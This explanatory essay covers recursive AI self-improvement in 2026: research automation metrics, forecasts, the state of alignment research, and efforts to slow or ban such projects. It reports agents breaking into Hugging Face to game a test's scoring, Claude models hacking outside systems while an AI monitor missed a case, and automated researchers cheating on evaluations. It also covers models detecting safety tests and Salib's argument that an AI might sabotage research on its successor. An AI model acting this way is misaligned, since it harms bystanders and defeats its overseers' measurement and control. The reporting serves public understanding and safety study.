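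This is one of the more worrying results of the year, because people often name research taste as something AI lacks. But when the same experiment is scored by the quality of the final result, progress doubles only every 14.6 months and shows no recent acceleration. The newest models reach the expert's level much sooner, but their final results haven't improved at the same rate. That would matter for a successor, which has to be better than anything the experts have made.

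### What is still missing

*Research judgement.* TasteVal gives every researcher the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. A separate test, *TASTE*, suggests that this is harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

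Guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs the model's true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. The experts could also be wrong about which proposals were better, so the test measures agreement with them rather than success in research. Still, there is no comparable evidence that a model chooses research directions as well as it designs experiments.

*Autonomy in the main training runs.* A TasteVal problem takes at most 120 hours, while training a leading model can take months. The most direct evidence on whether AI could manage such a run is METR's finding that it still can't make the most important contributions to training by itself. But even if an AI could manage its company's most expensive run, the company would want people in charge, because one bad decision might waste months of work. So the lack of autonomous runs is stronger evidence of what companies allow than of what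 their models could do.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment. Choosing experiments better also makes a shortage less serious. If Opus 5.5 really can plan experiments that need less than half as much computing power as an expert's, using it is like having 2.3 times as many machines. That advantage would disappear if small experiments stopped predicting what works at full scale.

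An AI can produce far more work than anyone can carefully check. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. An AI that judged its own work by those tests alone would have accepted all of those changes.

Research results can mislead in the same way. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%.

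Mistakes of this kind would be especially harmful in a self-improvement loop. If an AI builds its successor on 20 findings and each has a 5% chance of being noise, the chance that all 20 are real is only 36%. Changes based on false findings might only waste computing power, but some could also make the successor worse at catching the next mistake.

### How long it might take

Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence disagree by more than a decade.

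| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | About a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year | METR's findings at Anthropic |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely than he had thought | AI sped up research far more in 2026 than he expected |
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year | Extrapolation from Anthropic's own figures |
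| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI in about three years (median) | Rapid growth in time horizons, followed by a slowdown |
| Thomas Kwa, METR | AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032 | A simple mathematical model from February 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and full automation by 2040 (median) | Research needs more than extra thinking |

These forecasts cover different events. Automating one company's research could come well before superintelligence, and full automation of the economy would also need machines that can do physical work.

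Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate was a large surprise. *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered alarmist, placed a speed-up of this size in early 2027, a few months later than METR found it. Forecasters should change their minds after an error like that, but their new forecasts depend heavily on a report whose best evidence is secret.

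A straight line through Anthropic's figures of about 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% early in 2028, which roughly matches Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz. But the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest, so the last 20% could take much longer than the first 20%.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have divided their computing power. Training by trial and reward used to take a small share, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power, and that growth will be hard to sustain after 2030. METR's figures from November 2026 show no sign of the slowdown yet.

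Erdil gave his forecast in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, three weeks after METR's report. In essays for Epoch AI in 2025, he had argued that automated researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. He also thought AI lacked many abilities that real jobs require. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence against a shortage in the next year, but not against one that appears when AI is doing ten times as much research.

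Much of this disagreement is about f, which is how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. Suppose the time horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The table shows when the time horizon would reach one year of a person's work (2,000 hours), and when it would reach 1,000 such years, which might be roughly the effort that goes into a new leading model.

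| f | One person-year | 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Early 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.0 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2031 |
| 1.2 | Early 2030 | Early 2054 |

The three values give fairly similar dates for the first milestone and extremely different ones for the second. An f of 1.12 would put the second milestone in 2040, the same year as Erdil's median. Someone could therefore accept every measurement of current progress and still expect full automation to take more than a decade, as long as each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. (Extrapolating this far from tests of a few days' work is very speculative, and a large team's project is not simply one very long task.)

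We can't yet tell from the 2026 measurements which row is right. Time horizons suggest an f of about 1. Anthropic's index sped up, but if it sped up only once and then grew steadily, f would still be 1 after the speed-up. METR saw evidence that some growth rates at Anthropic had recently risen further, which would suggest a lower f, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence in the report that METR found most informative.

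## 2026: Whether alignment research is falling behind

Muehlhauser's 2012 claim that capability research was winning could mean today that capability research has far more people and money, that it is improving faster, or that alignment won't be ready by the time somebody builds a system that needs it. Only the last is dangerous in itself. Alignment could be a small, slow field and still finish in time if the problem turns out to be fairly easy or full RSI is decades away.

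### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the newest count, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. (Two people working half-time count as one.) About 500 more do non-technical work, up from 100. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a longer trend, from roughly 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model to about six times as many in 2025.

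Technical safety also includes work such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so probably fewer than 600 people were working on alignment itself. But the count may be too low, because it comes from a list of organisations, and readers soon named some that its author had never come across. It can also miss engineers who spend part of their week making a company's models follow instructions. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from better searching, as most of the growth in the surveys of AGI projects did.

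Capability research is harder to count because it is hard to separate from ordinary engineering, and companies rarely report how they divide their staff and computers. Shares of published papers would be a poor substitute, since companies keep much of their most valuable capability research secret. But one company's funding gives a sense of the scale. Recursive, which is tiny compared with OpenAI or Google, raised $650 million in May 2026, more than $1 million for every technical safety researcher in the 2025 count.

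As in 2012, this imbalance doesn't show which field will finish first. The safety field's slower growth may matter more. Doubling in three years is quick for a research field, but at the pace METR measured in 2026, time horizons would double ten times in that time.

### What the break-ins showed

The break-ins of July 2026 are the most detailed evidence of how well current alignment holds up under pressure. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the secret message board joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

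The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in these findings suggests a wider plan. But OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of the agents' abilities, so cheating was a failure of goal alignment. Breaking into a bystander's computers to cheat was also a failure of value alignment.

At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage that a reader quotes under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of the investigators' report. The other 500 or so agents that stayed out of the attack did not necessarily refuse, since they could have stayed out for many other reasons.

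OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at, and the investigation covered nothing after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) starts it on 26 June. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That makes their report easier to rely on than METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which had most of its best evidence redacted.

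In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything, and has agreed to let METR investigate.

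Being told that it was all a simulation partly excuses the AI's behavior, so these cases are better evidence of carelessness than of bad goals. How the fourth case was found is at least as worrying. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, and that they missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Four cases is a very small number, but the miss matters because most plans for supervising advanced AI rely on AI to do much of the monitoring.

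METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to find out what motives lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced those motives.

A self-improvement loop would look much more like these tests than like ordinary use. It would involve large numbers of agents working for days with little supervision, each trying to raise a score. The tests don't show that Claude or ChatGPT is likely to attack anyone in ordinary use.

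### Grades for the companies' plans

Outside experts have also graded how well companies are preparing for much more capable systems. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
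|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers gave some credit for research on reading models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning, but objected that "detection is not prevention". A company that catches its model planning to deceive people still has to work out how to make a model that won't plan to deceive them.

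The grades also give a rough idea of how the companies are changing. Of the eight companies the institute had graded six months earlier, one improved overall, three stayed the same and four got worse. Over the same months, the companies' models became much more capable.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these grades. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the reviewers runs an advocacy group. The grades are based largely on what companies disclose, and only five of the nine answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that does good work in private would get a poor grade. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach. Mistral releases open models, which anyone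 can download and alter.

But secrecy probably doesn't explain the top companies' marks. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the July break-ins did not affect the grades.

### The case that alignment is keeping up

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks leading models are becoming more aligned with each new version. Most people who use them would probably agree that they usually do what they're asked. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep it that way. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer, points out that a business needs an AI that tells everyone the truth, particularly when they don't want to hear it.

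If alignment makes a product better, capability and alignment are partly the same work, and the count of 600 people leaves out much of the alignment work. This weakens the claim that alignment is far behind. But some alignment work also advances capability research. For example, a model that reliably follows long instructions is both safer to use and a better automated researcher.

Commercial pressure mostly fixes faults that customers notice, though. It would do much less about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something its makers can't check. Leike conceded in January 2026 that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. People can still read most of what they produce and tell when it's wrong. Herd thinks good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when working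 by itself.

Leike answers that humans need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. He considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman AI directly, which the model can then work on.

### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic has tested the first part of that plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that stands in for humans supervising an AI smarter than they are:

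1. A small, weak model labels training examples and makes a lot of mistakes. In the main task, it judges which of two chatbot answers is better.
2. A larger, stronger model learns from those labels, using any method the researcher can think of.
3. A separate server compares the stronger model's judgements with the correct ones, which the researcher never sees, and returns a score.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

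(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up at 60%, no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches 80%.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23, or 64.6% in this example. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing code and findings on a forum, and reached 0.97, or 79.4%. The copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

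The agents weren't much cheaper than people. Two researchers working seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study, would cost $16,800. But a company can start nine more agents whenever it likes, which it can't do with experienced alignment researchers.

The agents did best when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

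Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding without any redesign, so it didn't just exploit a quirk of one dataset. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system. The method estimates how far to trust each of the weak model's labels, partly by comparing it with the strong model's own prediction before training, and then trains on the corrected labels. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. On that data, the strong model's predictions were too weak a signal to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those predictions might have helped, and they tried only one method,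 so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at full scale, though there is also no evidence yet that it works there.

The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to be judging and read off the answer. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. Limiting how often agents could submit work stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

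A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered problems closer to everyday alignment. Teams of five agents had up to 48 hours to work on each of ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their methods reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

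Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

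These experiments are strong evidence that AI can help with alignment. They also suggest that the shortage of researchers matters less than it did, at least for faults we already know how to measure.

### Why automation might speed up capability first

Simon Lermen, who had earlier helped strip the safety training from Llama 2, accepts that AI can do some alignment research. But in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), he gives several reasons why he expects it to help capability research much more.

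Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research, mainly because capability is hard to fake. If a model fails to fix a bug, the failure soon shows because the program still crashes. An automated researcher can therefore try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Alignment has few scores like that, and a dishonest model can appear honest. If it recognises a test, it may behave well during the test.

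Models often recognise tests. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while a tool that reads the model's internal activity found signs of test awareness in 29%. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's running news list, *AI safety*, included a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, and a warning from Britain's AI safety institute that monitoring is improving too slowly compared with the models.

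Alignment also raises questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as what an AI should do when two people with authority over it give it conflicting orders in an emergency. Capability researchers can mostly ignore such questions.

Finally, Lermen doubts that people could keep up with what automated researchers produce. Ten thousand agents each writing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about a ten-thousandth of that. They would need a trustworthy AI to summarise the rest, but making AI trustworthy is the problem the research was supposed to solve.

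The reading problem is probably less severe than this suggests, because nobody needs to read every intermediate thought. In the follow-up experiment, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and another AI checked the paper against the code. People could then read only the papers on the few methods that worked. But this relies on the AI checker, and someone who reads only the paper could miss sabotage in the code.

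Anthropic partly agrees with Lermen. It says most alignment problems are "fuzzier" than the weak-to-strong problem, which it chose because that problem has one objective score. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge the fuzzy problems too. That would require methods that work across many subjects, and the second-best method failed when it was applied to code instead of chat.

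There is also no agreed way to decide when to trust an AI with this work. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no test for it. An AI that can contribute a great deal to alignment research could probably also do a great deal of damage, so it would have to be fairly well aligned before anyone could safely use it.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* estimates how easily AI could speed up safety research compared with capability research. It scores five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI could speed up more easily. The averages for each group are below.

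| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
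| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

These numbers are one person's judgements after about a week's thought, combined with ratings from chatbots, so they can't show how large the difference is. They are more useful for seeing what the argument depends on. Capability research has much clearer feedback, but it also needs much more computing power, and these two factors nearly cancel out. Doubling the weight on computing power would give averages of 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability.

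The dispute over computing power also matters to whether alignment research is falling behind, because a shortage would slow capability research much more than alignment theory, which needs very little computing power. Without a shortage, capability research would probably advance faster than alignment research.

A commenter on the same post added another point in safety's favour. As models take on tasks that last weeks, measuring whether a new model is better will also take weeks, which will slow capability research, while much alignment research could still use short tasks.

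Companies can also influence the order. They could use each new model on safety research for a month before using it on anything else, or promise a fixed share of their computing power to safety research. Lermen's argument applies if they instead follow the easiest rewards, which competition makes likely.

### Whether a self-improving AI would wait

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might give humans more time by refusing to improve itself. He points out that the usual reasons for humans to fear a superhuman AI are also reasons for an AI to fear its successor.

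Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips, and during training it comes to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the measure of the original reward, but it's a disaster for the first AI, because it will use all the metal for casting and may destroy the first AI to stop it from interfering. Copying the reward doesn't help, since neither AI values the reward itself. Their actual values are spread across billions of weights that the first AI can't read.

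A sensible AI would then hold off until it had solved alignment for itself. Whether it holds off depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. The six possible orders lead to three outcomes.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk before it can do either of the others | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
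| Improves itself, then sees the risk, then learns to align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Learns to align before it sees the risk | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |

Salib thinks the low-danger outcome is by far the most likely, because seeing the risk is easier than building a better AI, and alignment is harder than both. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can build a better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human level, at least if the AIs had any influence over it. Humans could use the pause to solve alignment first.

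Progress had not levelled off by the end of 2026, and Claude was helping to build its successors. This shows that Salib's argument offers little protection while people are in charge of the process. It doesn't refute the argument, because today's systems still can't do everything an average person can, and people decide when to train the next model. An AI that objected would have to refuse the work or secretly sabotage it. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage it by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

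The argument also assumes that the AI would notice its goals changing. The self-improving agents that Shao and colleagues tested became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they improved, but they kept improving themselves. Some improvements would carry little risk to an AI's goals, such as moving to faster chips or running short-lived copies of itself that shut down when they finish a task. Salib replies that large gains in speed alone could change what an AI values, and that running many copies could create rivals. His point about speed seems more plausible for a thousandfold speed-up than for a twofold one.

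An AI that solved alignment would have solved it only for itself. It could pass its own goals on to a successor whether or not they were good for people, and simple goals might be easier to pass on. If each part of a goal had a 99% chance of surviving a redesign, a goal with one part, such as making as many paper clips as possible, would survive 99% of the time, while a goal with 20 parts, still a very crude description of what people care about, would survive intact only about 82% of the time.

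If a learned goal is hidden in unreadable weights, a simple one may be almost as hard to copy as a complicated one. But to the extent that simple goals are easier to copy, Salib's pause would hold back the wrong AIs, because one that cared about people would have more reason to wait than one that only wanted paper clips.

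## 2026: Attempts to slow or ban such projects, and who would remain outside them

In 2026, employees, executives, legislators and campaigners tried to slow or stop self-improving AI. By early December, none had obtained a binding rule against it. Their proposals would apply to very different groups of builders.

| Attempt | Date | Force in early December | Builders it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
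| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | 28 July | A request to the US government | None yet, though it aims at every leading developer |
| Amodei's call to slow down | September | Voluntary | Companies that choose to join |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | A bill in Congress | Anyone subject to US law |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Six companies |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | 12 November | Undecided | Five companies |
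| Amodei's outline of a law | 30 November | A proposal | Leading US companies |

### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement by employees of the leading AI companies. They warn that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

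The statement had 1,134 signers on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and about 1,337 by the time Clark's newsletter *Import AI 467* came out. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

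The open letter from frontier lab employees was easy for companies to support because it doesn't ask them to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this is part of what made the letter so good, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or when to act.

The government already had some power over releases. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). But a model can help build its successor without being released, so controlling releases would not address most of the signers' concerns.

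### Amodei's call and the people who refused

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called on companies to slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

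His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly as much access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Pei Wang made a similar argument against early safety research in 2012. Amodei uses it to argue for slowing down now, since today's models are worth studying.

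OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed pacing to get alignment right, but didn't want a handful of companies to control the oversight. Others refused or objected:

- Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China.
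- Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe. Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same, as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* recounts.
- Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also disagreed with the call.
- Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies from one country would set the limits for everyone, protected by a waiver from competition law.
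- David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought that regulation was not enough and wanted an indefinite international moratorium.

A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outsiders checking compliance, because governments were probably too slow.

The companies instead got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of them limits how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei and Musk signed it, but so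 did Zuckerberg and Huang, which suggests that its terms weren't demanding.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop, regardless of what others did, if it couldn't show that the risk was low enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a critic's list of complaints that includes this change. Anthropic now says it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did so too, according to the Los Angeles Times.

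A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. It could avoid this by stopping only if all its competitors do, but that condition is hard to meet. If there were ten competitors and each had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all ten would join would be only about 35%.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and the signers accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Such a statement can put pressure on a company that markets itself as careful, but it would have little effect on a developer without that reputation to protect.

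Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

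### A speed limit for self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block models that were too dangerous. To slow self-improvement, it would also bar a much more capable model from helping to develop the next leading models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this rule to itself.

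The wait would probably delay a company by less than its full length, because staff could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a productivity gain with the best internal model as with the one before it. If progress rises with the cube root of how fast people work, as in the earlier example, going back to the previous model would slow progress by about 21%, so a 90-day wait would delay the company by about 19 days.

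That estimate depends on informal staff polls, and the burden would be greater if the new model did most of the research on its own. But a rule that imposes little burden is easier to pass, and its main benefit may be the chance to find a model's faults before they carry over to a successor.

The law would apply only to the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks it would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. The exemption for smaller companies could also leave out companies like Recursive, which is trying to build self-improving AI.

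In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the rules would have enough force. He expects a company could game its risk reports. He also says evaluators haven't received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

### Bans and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason.

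The effect would depend on what counts as superintelligent. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", while Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as AI that can exceed human capabilities. The second description covers a chess program, even though humans can control one.

*Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Any list of precursors runs this risk. A list that included finding security flaws or writing AI training code, for example, would cover products that people already use. Supporters could answer that a ban has to apply before a system is superintelligent, because afterwards may be too late.

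In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report), but Trump could veto the bill.

The narrower ban would also be hard to define. If RSI includes any AI that helps to build a better one, the ban would cover ordinary coding assistants at every AI company and university research such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. If RSI means only a process with no humans in it, a company could avoid the ban by employing one person to approve changes. At 30 seconds each, that person could approve 1,000 changes in a little over eight hours, without understanding many of them. A workable ban would probably need a rule for how much checking counts as human involvement.

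On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger.

This discourages executives from warning the public, because their warnings can be used as evidence against their companies. Richard Socher of Recursive, who puts the chance of extinction at zero, has supplied much less such evidence. Even a complete victory would directly bind only the companies in the case.

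### Governments and firms abroad

An American law or court order would not stop a developer in Beijing, and it might not apply to the US government's own laboratories. Amodei set out four possible agreements with China, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest:

1. ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
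2. test models for dangerous abilities before release
3. set a speed limit on AI that improves itself
4. slow down or pause AI development as a whole

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the paper that the cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current world. Missiles are also easier to count than research projects. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a new model.

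How much the US could slow down without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead were nine months, each new model were delayed by 90 days, and Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the lead would disappear after three models. If each delay actually set US developers back by only 19 days, the lead would last for 14 models.

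China also has less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but the gap makes China less likely to race far ahead during a short American slowdown, especially if research needs a lot of computing power.

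Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting chip exports, preventing the theft of models, and stopping rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, slowing American development would slow Chinese development too.

### Small groups with downloaded models

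A small group doesn't have to train a leading model if another developer releases the weights of one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for Chinese models gives a rough idea of the open-weight lag in late 2026. However, his estimate is a rival's and also covers closed Chinese models.

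At the pace METR measured in 2026, a model three months behind the best public ones would have a time horizon of about 15 hours instead of 27, and a model a year behind would have a time horizon of less than three hours. But if the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with a 27-hour time horizon by late 2027, and nobody will be able to recall it after that, whatever law Congress passes.

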